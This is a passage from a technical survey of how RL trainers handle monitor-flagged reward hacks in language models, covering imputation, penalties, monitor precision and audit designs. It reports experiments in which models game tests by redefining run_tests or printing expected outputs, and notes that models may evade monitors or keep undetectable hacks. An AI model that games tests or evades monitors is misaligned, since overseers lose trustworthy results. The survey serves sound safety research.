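The centered advantages balance exactly, but σ is smallest when both draws are 0, so dividing by it enlarges the negative advantages most. If four of the six unflagged responses passed, the same calculation gives a bias of +0.03, and if three passed, the bias is zero by symmetry. Random draws therefore slightly discourage flagged responses on hard prompts and slightly encourage them on easy ones. The bias is larger in lopsided groups, reaching −0.06 for one flagged response among 16 when only one of the other 15 passed.

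This small bias probably matters less than the noise. A trainer can avoid both by replacing the flagged reward with u and computing σ from only the unflagged responses.

### Averaging over several draws

Replacing a flagged reward with a single random draw treats a guess as an observation. The standard remedy is *multiple imputation*. As Chasalow and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits a Bayesian model to the observed data, draws several values for each gap, analyzes each completed dataset separately and combines the results. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread shows how much uncertainty the missing values add.

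In policy gradient training, the analysis is the gradient calculation. Only the advantages differ between completed groups, while the texts and their gradients ∇log π stay the same, so a trainer can average the advantages over many draws and compute the gradient once. Averaging over D independent sets of draws divides the variance they cause by D. With centered advantages, the average approaches the result of filling in u. With normalized advantages, it approaches the biased value, −0.03 in the example, because averaging does not remove bias.

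An ordinary gradient step uses only the average of the draws and discards their disagreement, which was the main reason for making several. When imputing missing states, Chasalow and colleagues use the disagreement by making one update for each imputed state, at a fraction of the usual learning rate. If the imputations agree, the fractions add up to about one full update, and if they disagree, the update is spread over several states and changes each of them less. Imputed rewards all belong to the same response, so the update can't be spread this way and conflicting draws cancel.

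A fully Bayesian version would also treat the pass rate as uncertain, since u comes from only a few responses. This brings back some of the fair coin's bias. Suppose every pass rate is equally likely beforehand and none of seven unflagged responses passed. The predicted chance that the next response passes is then 1/9, so a lone flagged hack has an expected centered advantage of +0.10, compared with zero under a sibling draw.

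### Training on random rewards alone

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) randomized every reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, using GRPO with groups of 16, and gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Gains were also large when the probability of a 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or got worse.

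The random reward is independent of whether the answer is correct, so the expected advantage of every response is zero. Even if most rewarded answers are correct, the model doesn't learn which answers are right, because most penalized answers are then correct too.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. They took eight training steps on each batch of responses, so clipping could affect the later steps. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, only negative advantages still contribute to the gradient, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, the average push is upward. With limits of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so clipping favors what the model already tends to write.

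One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and they were correct roughly twice as often as the others. Random rewards raised the share to 96%. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the changes in accuracy under random rewards to the algorithm. They trained the same model with two methods designed to follow the true policy gradient, and its accuracy stayed flat under random rewards. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one random seed and fell under another. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

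Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the unclipped part averages to zero while a small systematic bias can accumulate. Their training runs are stronger evidence, since accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The model's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its responses are, consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy doesn't explain the gains either.

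Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit more from random rewards. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger model improved from 66% to 74% on average over six runs, while a small Qwen model improved only from 48% to 49%. They define the damage from random rewards as the total advantage that correct answers lose compared with true rewards. For c correct answers in a group of G, the expected damage is c(G − c)/G. This formula is symmetric, so a model with 4 correct answers out of 16 suffers the same expected damage as one with 12. The analysis gives a reason why very accurate models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

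The main rival explanation is that the test problems were in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither could do this on a newly released benchmark. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The researchers suggest that clipping reinforces memorized answers because the model already assigns them high probability.

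Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made the untrained Qwen model much less accurate, and that training with spurious rewards largely restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with standardized evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform what a better prompt achieves without training.

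Contamination cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. This was the largest average gain among twelve versions from the same stage, and the worst of them lost an average of 11.8 points.

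Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later version of the model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version gained more, so the difference must come partly from the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, treats the explanation as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### Random rewards for a flagged minority

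No published experiment appears to have randomized only the flagged rewards. Experiments that randomized every reward are a poor substitute because they measured accuracy rather than hacking, and their rewards did not depend on the response text. When only flagged rewards are replaced, the monitor determines which responses get random rewards, and the others keep informative ones. If the replacements are fair coin flips, they favor the flagged responses on hard prompts. Experiments that randomize every reward favor no response on average, and they cannot show this effect because they have no unflagged group for comparison.

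They do show that a model can change even when the expected advantage is zero. If training turns noise into a drift toward common behavior, as Shao et al. and Oertell et al. suggest, the effect of sibling draws on hacking could depend on how common hacking already is. In the run_tests environment, fewer than one response in 1,000 was a hack or an attempted hack before training, so the drift would probably work against hacking at first. Once most responses were hacks, the drift could help entrench them.

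Taking only one step per batch would remove the effect of clipping, but random rewards can still have a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues prove that, without clipping, random rewards change the model's expected entropy by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. With two possible responses, entropy falls on average if the more likely one has a probability below 0.82 and rises if its probability is higher.

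If accuracy rises after a trainer randomizes flagged rewards, the repair may not be the cause, since training on entirely random rewards can also raise accuracy in some models. The run_tests experiments used Qwen3-4B, and Wu and colleagues report signs of memorized math problems in the Qwen3 family as well. Training the same model on entirely random rewards, over several seeds, would show how large a gain to expect when the rewards carry no information.

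## Fixed low rewards and penalties

In trials of programs that help people stop smoking, researchers often count anyone who drops out as still smoking. A penalty for flagged responses is the same kind of imputation, because the trainer fills the gap with a fixed, pessimistic value c, whatever the siblings earned. If a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing, the main choices, from mildest to harshest, are:

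- a *discount*, between a and b, which pays a flagged pass less than other passes but more than a failure;
- the failure reward b, which is the true reward of a hack;
- the reflected penalty 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it;
- a still lower value.

Many trainers subtract a penalty from the recorded reward instead of replacing it. In the run_tests environment, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5. Wong and colleagues subtracted 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 3.0 reward for passing the tests, so a flagged pass earned 2.0, 0.5 or −2.5. The first value is a discount, the second equals the failure reward, and the third is the reflected penalty, which is as far below the failure reward as an unflagged pass is above it. Subtraction also lowers the reward of a flagged failure, so it discourages failed hacks too.

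### When every pass is a hack

Li and colleagues analyze a group in which the model never solved the exercise. Of the K responses, k are hacks, the rest are failures, and the trainer catches every hack. Before any repair, the mean reward is b + (a − b)k/K, so the centered advantages are

- (a − b)(K − k)/K for each hack;
- −(a − b)k/K for each failure.

Giving the hacks a reward of c instead of a changes a − b to c − b in both expressions, which multiplies every advantage by (c − b)/(a − b). The table shows the result for three hacks and five failures, with a = 1 and b = 0.

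| Reward of a caught hack | Factor | Hacks, centered | Failures, centered | Hacks, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 1 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +1.29 |
| 0.5 (discount) | 0.5 | +0.313 | −0.188 | +1.29 |
| 0 (failure reward) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (reflected penalty) | −1 | −0.625 | +0.375 | −1.29 |
| −3 | −3 | −1.875 | +1.125 | −1.29 |

A discount still favors the hacks, the failure reward removes the push toward them, and the reflected penalty exactly reverses it. Normalization keeps only the sign of the factor, so a discount has no effect after normalization, like the contaminated group mean earlier. Real training code adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the normalized result depend slightly on c. Li and colleagues prove that 2b − a is the only fixed value that exactly reverses the push under both forms of the advantage, whatever that constant is.

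Discounts can also fail in groups with correct answers. By the v − u formula, a discounted hack is still reinforced if its reward is above the unflagged mean. If one in five unflagged siblings passed, any replacement above 0.2 gives the flagged responses a positive advantage. Li and colleagues report a similar finding with HackFree-GRPO, a 2026 method that discounts and filters responses according to a detector's score. They find that a discounted hack can keep a positive advantage under centering.

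### Why the correct reward can teach nothing

When c = b, every response in the all-hack group has its true reward, and the group produces no update. This is correct under the true reward, which gives a hack and an honest failure the same score. But if the model has already learned to hack on exercises it cannot solve, training on those exercises does not correct it, even with a perfect monitor.

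Giving caught hacks the failure reward can even favor them slightly if the grader gives badly formed answers a lower reward. In Li and colleagues' environments, badly formed answers earn 0, while a well-formed failure in the run_tests environment earns 0.5. Suppose a group has three caught hacks at 0.5, four failures at 0.5 and one malformed answer at 0. The mean is 0.44, so each hack gets an advantage of +0.06. The reflected penalty of −2.5 avoids this because no other response can earn less.

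In a group that also has correct answers, the reflected penalty does more than reverse a hack's advantage. If the monitor caught all three hacks in the group of eight, a reward of −1 would change each hack's advantage from +0.375 to −0.875. Li and colleagues show that an exact reversal requires a reward of 2μ − a, where a is the hack's original reward and μ is the mean reward of the responses that are not hacks. Here a is 1 and μ is 0.4, so each hack would get a reward of −0.2 and an advantage of −0.375. The trainer can compute this reward only after checking every passing response in the group.

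### Experiments on the replacement value

Li and colleagues tested the replacement value on Qwen3-4B in the run_tests environment, starting from a checkpoint at which 24% of training responses were hacks. At each of 40 steps, the model answered each of 16 exercises 16 times. The trainer ran the real tests either on all passing responses or only on those in eight of the 16 groups, and replaced the reward of any hack it found.

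| Passes checked | Reward of a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.40% |
| Eight random groups | 0.5 | 42.46% |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.37% |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All, three runs | 0.5 | 21.09%, 1.37%, 8.36% |
| All, three runs | −2.5 | 0% in each |

With a reward of 0.5, a checked group whose passes were all hacks contributed no update, while training continued to reinforce hacks in the unchecked groups. With a reward of −2.5, the caught hacks produced updates against hacking that were strong enough to outweigh this reinforcement. Correct answers also rose, from 39.9% to 44.8% of responses. The rows for eight groups each come from one run, but the difference between 46% and almost zero is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between the runs in the table.

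The rows in which the trainer checked everything are more surprising, because hacks remained even though a reward of 0.5 for every hack amounts to training on true rewards. One reason is that unsolved exercises gave no correction. Another is that a correct answer that also overwrites run_tests keeps its full reward. Such answers made up another 16% of responses in the run that ended with 21% hacks. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12% of responses defined their own run_tests in any of the three runs, although the trainer never penalized a correct answer for doing so.

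As this explanation predicts, hacking was more common on harder exercises. On exercises kept out of training, a model trained with full checking and a reward of 0.5 hacked in 4.46% of responses to the hardest third and 0.17% of responses to the easiest third. With a reward of −2.5, the rate on the hardest third was 0.01%.

The failure reward may still be enough to prevent hacking from becoming common in the first place. It did so with exact labels in the earlier benchmark comparing penalties with screening, which started with a model that almost never hacked. In Li and colleagues' runs, hacking was already common and had to be removed.

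Making the penalty harsher than the reflected value adds little when the algorithm normalizes advantages. Li and colleagues found that a reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking in one run that checked a third of all passes, concentrated in the groups with the fewest passes. That fits the table above, where any value below b has the same normalized effect. When they checked only a tenth of the passes, a reward of −11.5 held hacking to 2% around steps 16 to 20, but hacking was back at 10% by the end.

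A very harsh penalty also weakens the training signal from the rest of the group. In the group of eight with two flagged hacks, the normalized advantage of an unflagged pass is 2.07 higher than that of an unflagged failure if the hacks get 0, 1.28 higher if they get −1, and only 0.24 higher if they get −9. At −9, training reinforces unflagged failures two-thirds as strongly as passes.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, provide a comparison with a realistic monitor. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts, such as printing the expected outputs of the example tests. The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass, ψ is a score between 0 and 1 from a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some training problems had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. After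 the first 20 of 120 training steps, tests on other problems, with correct tests, gave these averages:

| λ | Reward of a pass with ψ = 1 | Share of passes that cheated | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The discount did not help with this monitor, though with another it lowered the cheating share to 52.5%. At λ = 1, a shortcut that scores slightly less than 1 still earns more than a failed attempt that doesn't cheat. After more training, this penalty eliminated cheating with the first monitor but not with the second, where half of passes still involved cheating.

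Jiang and colleagues tested λ = 2 only on a training set without the faulty problems. This setting gives a fully detected pass the reflected penalty. The cheating share was 2.4%, compared with 4.7% at λ = 10 and 85.1% with no penalty. Honest passes were equally common at both penalties, so the harsher penalty did no visible damage here, perhaps because few groups still contained detected shortcuts once cheating was rare.

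### When a discount is enough

Khalifa and colleagues reduced hacking by rewarding detected hacks less than correct answers. In Countdown-Code, the model that had learned to hack from its fine-tuning data received 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 for a detected hack, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failure. Hacking fell below 20% in every case, lower rewards suppressed it more, and the true reward continued to improve. Prompts that told the model not to tamper with the tests reduced hacking faster, but the stricter of the two prompts also drove the true reward to zero.

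This is probably because the model could solve many of these puzzles honestly. With clean fine-tuning data, it had reached a true reward of about 0.78. If honest attempts earn that much on average, even a hack worth 0.75 falls slightly below the group average, and one worth 0.25 falls below it on all but the hardest puzzles. In *HACKTRACE*, honest attempts passed much less often, and they never passed on the faulty problems.

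The penalty also reduced cheating on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 38% of passing solutions involved cheating after training without a penalty, and this share fell to 15% as the penalty grew. On LeetCode exercises, it fell from 14% to 3%.

### Penalties that depend on a score

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, propose *Advantage Modification*, which reduces the rewards of suspicious responses before the algorithm computes advantages. They first compared a model's activations on 60 pairs of sentences, one of which described taking a shortcut and the other doing the task properly. The average difference gives a direction in activation space, and a response's position along it gives a suspicion score. They then standardized the scores within each group and penalized only responses with a positive standardized score z. They tried two formulas:

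- additive: r′ = r − αz;
- multiplicative: r′ = r[1 − α s(z)], where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The models could rewrite the tests for LeetCode exercises, and received a reward of 3.5 for passing them and 0.5 for code that compiled but failed. After ordinary training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its evaluation responses. With α = 2, the additive version reduced this to 64.8% and the multiplicative version to 24.9%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding rates were 78.9%, 47.8% and 15.1%.

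Raising the multiplicative penalty from α = 1 to α = 2 had the largest effect, cutting Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. Further increases made little difference. Roughly between α = 1 and α = 2, the penalty goes from reducing a hack's reward to making it negative. A hack with z = 1 receives 0.94 at α = 1, more than an honest failure, but −1.62 at α = 2. Because s(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z, every penalized pass receives a negative reward at α = 2. Under the additive version at α = 2, the hack with z = 1 still receives 1.5.

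Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative version's advantage to its larger effect on high rewards. Standardizing the scores probably matters too. If a fraction h of a group's responses are hacks, and all hacks have one score and all other responses a lower one, each hack has a standardized score of z = √((1 − h)/h). As h rises from 0.5 to 0.8, z falls from 1 to 0.5 and the additive penalty from 2 to 1. At h = 0.8, the multiplicative version still gives hacks a negative reward, −0.86. If every response hacks and gets the same score, neither version imposes a penalty.

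Standardizing also means that some responses score above average even in a group with no hacks. To measure how much this hurts performance, Wu and Tang trained the models without access to the tests. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of test exercises with no penalty, 15.0% with the multiplicative penalty and 12.7% with the additive one. Wu and Tang consider these differences small enough to be sampling variation.

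### How accurate the flags must be

A false positive penalizes a correct answer. In the group of eight, the reflected penalty gives the wrongly flagged answer an advantage of −1.125 instead of +0.75.

Whether flagged responses deserve a negative advantage on average depends on the *precision* of the flags, ρ, which is the fraction of flagged responses that are hacks. Suppose the monitor flags only passes, so every flagged response is either a hack or correct. Their mean true reward is then 1 − ρ. By the earlier error calculation, their average advantage under true rewards is negative when this is below u*, the mean true reward of the unflagged responses. The condition is

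ρ > 1 − u*.

Flagged responses should receive a negative average advantage only if the precision of the flags exceeds the true failure rate among unflagged responses. This threshold is 10% when 90% of the unflagged responses are correct, and 90% when only 10% are. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses to a hard prompt, with 20 hacks the precision was 0.49 and the threshold was 0.63, so the condition failed. With 200 hacks the precision was 0.90 and the threshold was 0.55, so it held. A trainer who estimates the threshold from recorded rewards will set it too low, because missed hacks make the unflagged responses look better than they are.

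If the monitor misses no corrupt rewards, the best constant reward for a flagged pass is its expected true reward, 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of flags that are correct. When flags are unreliable, the correct replacement is therefore a partly reduced reward. For example, if a quarter of flags are correct, the reward should be 0.75.

Early in training, the monitor's precision is usually low because hacks are rare. Suppose a model solves 20% of exercises when it does not hack, and the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 5% of correct answers. If 0.1% of responses are hacks, only 8% of flagged responses are hacks. Flagged responses should get a negative advantage on average only once hacks exceed about 4.5% of all responses.

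A penalty can still deter hacks when the monitor has low precision. If flagged attempts receive the failure reward, a hack in this example earns 0.1 on average, because the monitor misses one in ten hacks, while an honest attempt earns 0.19. The average update therefore disfavors hacking even when 92% of flags are wrong, although the wrong flags remove some of the signal from correct answers.

Wong and colleagues make a similar comparison for a monitor that is right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 3.0, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average. They estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25, assuming that 35% succeed and counting false positives. They say the monitor wrongly penalizes 10% of correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 matches a penalty on 10% of all honest attempts. If only correct attempts could be penalized, the average would be about 1.45, and hacking earns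 less than either figure.

On the same assumptions as the 1.25 figure, hacking earns less on average than an honest attempt once the monitor is right more than 82.5% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to 66%. With half the penalty, even a perfect monitor isn't enough, because a caught hack still earns 2.0 and an honest attempt earns 1.55. In the paper's experiments, low-weight penalties failed to reduce hacking. Heavier ones worked better but also increased the pressure on the model to evade the monitor.

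### A deliberate bias

The choice of c determines what the model learns to maximize. Relative to the true reward, a caught hack's reward is off by c − b, a flagged correct answer's by c − a, and a missed hack's by a − b. If flags depend only on the response, training with centered advantages therefore follows, on average, the gradient of

E[true reward] + (a − b) P(missed hack) − (b − c) P(caught hack) − (a − c) P(flagged correct answer).

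Setting c = b removes the term for caught hacks. Any lower value adds a preference for honest failure over hacking that the true reward doesn't contain, so the reflected penalty is a deliberate bias.

Some of that bias can cancel the bias from missed hacks. If the monitor catches a fraction q of hacks and misses the rest at random, the two hack terms cancel when

c = b − (a − b)(1 − q)/q.

If the monitor catches half of all hacks, this value is exactly the reflected penalty. If it catches 90%, the value is only slightly below b, so the reflected penalty discourages hacks more than true rewards would. If it catches a quarter, even the reflected penalty is too weak. The cancellation also fails if the monitor always misses the same kind of hack. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, penalizing the detectable hacks left a high rate of undetectable ones.

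A developer may also want the bias when the monitor catches every hack. If hacking is already common on exercises that the model cannot solve, the true rewards do not push the model away from hacking there, but a lower reward does. The developer may also think that an honest failure is better than a hack, because the failure is visible and the hack conceals it. The real test suite gives both the same score, so a penalty below b is closer to this developer's intended objective than the test suite's reward.

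If there are no false positives, the term for caught hacks shrinks as hacks disappear, so the penalty does little harm in the long run. The term for flagged correct answers remains, and it doubles when c goes from b to 2b − a. If the monitor flags 5% of correct answers, spread evenly, the reflected penalty lowers their average reward from 1 to 0.9, still well above that of failures. But if the monitor flags one valid solution to an exercise half of the time, that solution earns an average of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

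## Random audits and inverse-propensity weighting

The best replacement value in the previous sections always depended on something the trainer doesn't know, such as the precision of the flags or the share of hacks that the monitor catches. An audit, a costly but reliable check of a response's true reward, can supply that information. The trainer needs an outside source like this because it can't tell hacks from correct answers using the training data alone.

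### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The trainer records all prompts, responses, rewards, model parameters and gradients. In the group of eight, two correct answers and three hacks passed. In a hypothetical second world, those two answers are the hacks and the other three are correct. The grader gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same updates and the same record.

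Any guess from this record about whether a particular pass is a hack is therefore wrong in one of the two worlds, even if the trainer knows that some passes are hacks. The trainer also cannot guarantee that an update will make hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely, because an update that does this in one world does the reverse in the other. In a third world, all five passes are correct but the record is the same, so an alarm based on the record would go off just as often there as in a world with hacks.

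These proofs rule out guarantees that hold for every possible assignment of correct answers and hacks, but they don't imply that every monitor fails. A judge with outside knowledge of why a response should not redefine run_tests can exclude some of these assignments. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model adds no such knowledge. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't control whether it moves toward hacks or toward correct answers.

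Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a similar limit for reinforcement learning in general. In their model, each state has a true reward, which a state-dependent corruption function turns into the observed reward. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's sensor and produce the maximum reading. The paper measures performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the environment.

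If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof again pairs two worlds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The second world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption function so that the agent's observations stay the same. An agent that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other.

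Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't necessarily prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states were corrupt, high rewards were common and the agent could move freely. Even an agent that treated observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards could suffer nearly the maximum regret, because it had no way to learn which states were corrupt.

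Their main remedy is richer data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a corrupt reading against any other observation. They propose letting the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by having a person occasionally evaluate it with care. If readings from at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or by majority vote when it can observe it from more than 2q states. In the run_tests environment, a hack supplies the function that produces its own reward, and an audit with the real tests provides the safe observation.

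They also describe *quantilization*, a partial remedy that needs no extra data, in which the agent chooses at random among all high-reward states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method depends on corrupt states being a small minority of the high-reward ones, so it offers little protection once hacks make up a large share of passes.

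### Rewards that are missing by design

Suppose the trainer audits each passing response at random with a known probability p. Most true rewards are still missing, but the trainer has now chosen the missingness mechanism. Among passing responses, the chance of an audit does not depend on the true reward, so the rewards are missing at random (MAR). Every pass also has a positive chance of being audited, which provides the overlap that a monitor alone could not. Failures need no audit if the grader accepts every correct answer.

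Let c be the reward that the trainer wants a hack to receive on average, and R the reward it receives if an audit catches it. As shown earlier for random audits, a hack's expected reward is a + p(R − a), where a is the reward for passing. Setting this equal to c and solving for R gives

R = a + (c − a)/p.

Dividing the correction by the probability of making it is called *inverse-propensity weighting* (IPW). Li and colleagues trace the idea to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on survey sampling. Since centered advantages are linear in the rewards, the expected gradient is the same as if the trainer had audited every pass and given each hack a reward of c.

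When c equals the failure reward, this formula gives the value that canceled the effect of missed hacks in the previous section, with p in place of the monitor's catch rate. The trainer sets p, but the catch rate is usually uncertain and may be zero for some kinds of hack.

The weighting adds noise to the rewards. A hack's reward has variance (c − a)²(1 − p)/p, which grows quickly as p falls. In the group of eight, with p = 0.25 and c = 0, a caught hack receives −3. Each hack's expected advantage is the correct −0.25, but 42% of the time the audits catch none of the three hacks and the group trains on uncorrected rewards. If they catch exactly one, its reward of −3 lowers the group mean so much that the two uncaught hacks each get an advantage of +0.875, compared with +0.375 without audits.

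Flags can help to decide where to audit, provided that unflagged passes keep some chance of selection. Moya and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover passes with an audit probability of zero. A very small probability is also risky. Suppose the trainer can afford two audits on average in the group of eight, and c is 0:

| Probability of an audit | Two flagged hacks | Three unflagged passes, one a hack | Total variance of the hacks' rewards |
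|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| Concentrated on flags | 0.85 | 0.10 | 9.4 |
| Lowest variance | 0.54 | 0.31 | 4.0 |

Concentrating audits on flags doubles the variance, because the hack that was not flagged receives a reward of −9 in the rare case that an audit catches it. The best audit probabilities are proportional to the square root of the share of hacks in each category, so they differ less between categories than the levels of suspicion do.

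### Why normalization defeats the correction

IPW depends on rare, large penalties balancing the many occasions when a hack escapes. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those penalties. Suppose one response receives a negative reward R so large that differences among its siblings hardly matter. The group mean is then about R/K, which puts the caught response (K − 1)|R|/K below the mean and each sibling |R|/K above it. The sample standard deviation is about |R|/√K. After division, R cancels out:

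- the caught response has an advantage of −(K − 1)/√K;
- each sibling has an advantage of +1/√K.

For a group of eight, these limits are −2.47 and +0.35. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rewards can push a normalized advantage below the first limit. A harsher penalty therefore cannot make up for a lower audit rate, and every other response in a caught hack's group gets nearly the same positive advantage, whether it is a correct answer, an honest failure or another hack.

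They work through a group with four hacks and four failures. A pass earns 1.2, a failure earns 0.2, and the target for hacks is the reflected penalty, −0.8. With p = 0.28, a caught hack receives 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94. Splitting their example by the number of hacks caught shows where the bias arises:

| Hacks caught | Probability | Hack mass, centered | Hack mass, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
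| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Expected value under IPW | | −0.25 | +0.016 |
| Full audit | | −0.25 | −0.468 |

With centered advantages, the outcomes with several caught hacks are negative enough to balance those with few or none, so the average equals the result of a full audit. Normalization limits every outcome to between −0.47 and +0.47. The 27% of cases in which no hack is caught then outweigh all the others, and the expected update slightly reinforces hacks. As p approaches zero, the expected hack mass approaches its value without audits, +0.468, regardless of the penalty.

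IPW can still work with normalization if audits are frequent. In a group of two, with one hack and one failure, the hack's expected advantage is (1 − 2p)/√2, which is negative when the audit probability p is above one half. But a trainer who could audit more than half of all passes would have less need for weighting.

### Correcting the advantages of a whole group

A trainer can keep normalization and remain unbiased by applying the weight after normalizing. Li and colleagues take this method from a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. The trainer first computes ordinary normalized advantages from the recorded rewards, Aʷ. With probability q, it then audits every pass in the group, computes the advantages Aᶠ that follow from the corrected rewards, and uses

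A = Aʷ + (Aᶠ − Aʷ)/q.

Unaudited groups keep Aʷ. The average over both cases is (1 − q)Aʷ + qAʷ + (Aᶠ − Aʷ) = Aᶠ, the advantage under a full audit. Normalizing again afterward would bring back the bias.

In the group with four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 before an audit and −0.94 after one. With q = 0.28, the corrected advantage in an audited group is 0.94 − 1.87/0.28 = −5.75. This correction gives the right expected value, but an audited group penalizes hacks about six times as strongly as it would under a full audit, and the other 72% of such groups still reinforce them.

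### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

Random audits spend much of their budget on groups where a correction matters little, because a passing response has a smaller advantage when more of its group passes. In a group of 16, the advantage normalized by the sample standard deviation is 3.75 for a lone pass, 0.97 for each of eight passes and 0.25 for each of 15. If all the passes are hacks, auditing the group takes one check per pass and reverses each pass's advantage, so the benefit per check is proportional to that advantage. Groups with few passes are also more likely to come from problems that the model cannot solve honestly.

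Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in each batch, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have checked a set fraction of the batch's passes. If the next group would exceed that limit, they audit it with a probability that makes the expected number of checked passes equal the limit. They apply the reflected penalty to caught hacks without any weighting. They prove that this rule gives the lowest expected hack mass of any design that selects whole groups by pass count and uses a fixed penalty, provided that the benefit per check does not rise with the number of passes.

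The rule violates overlap by design, because groups with many passes usually have no chance of an audit. Nothing corrects for the hacks in those groups, so the update is a biased estimate of the full-audit update. In exchange, audits add very little randomness.

### How the designs performed in training

The first comparison used the run_tests environment, with the same starting checkpoint and number of training steps as the penalty experiments. Each design could audit about a third of all passes.

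| Audit design | Hacks in the last ten steps, three runs | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08%, 0%, 0.16% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Groups in random order | 36.33%, 51.68%, 45.00% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Individual passes at random | 45.62%, 49.92%, 55.78% | about twice the first row |
| Group-level correction | 0.12%, 3.44%, 0.16% | 1,394 to 1,470 |

The two middle designs used the reflected penalty without weighting, and arithmetic suggests why they failed. In a group whose passes are all hacks, a whole-group audit reverses the push toward hacks. If the audit happens with probability p, the average push is 1 − 2p times the original, so at p = 0.33 it still favors hacks. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes avoids this, because it reverses the push with certainty where the push is strongest. It also found hacks more often, in 55% to 63% of its checks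 over the first five steps, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were in random order.

The successful designs used fewer audits because the budget was a fraction of passes, and passes fell as hacks disappeared. On new exercises, models from the random-order runs hacked in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% for the fewest-passes-first runs.

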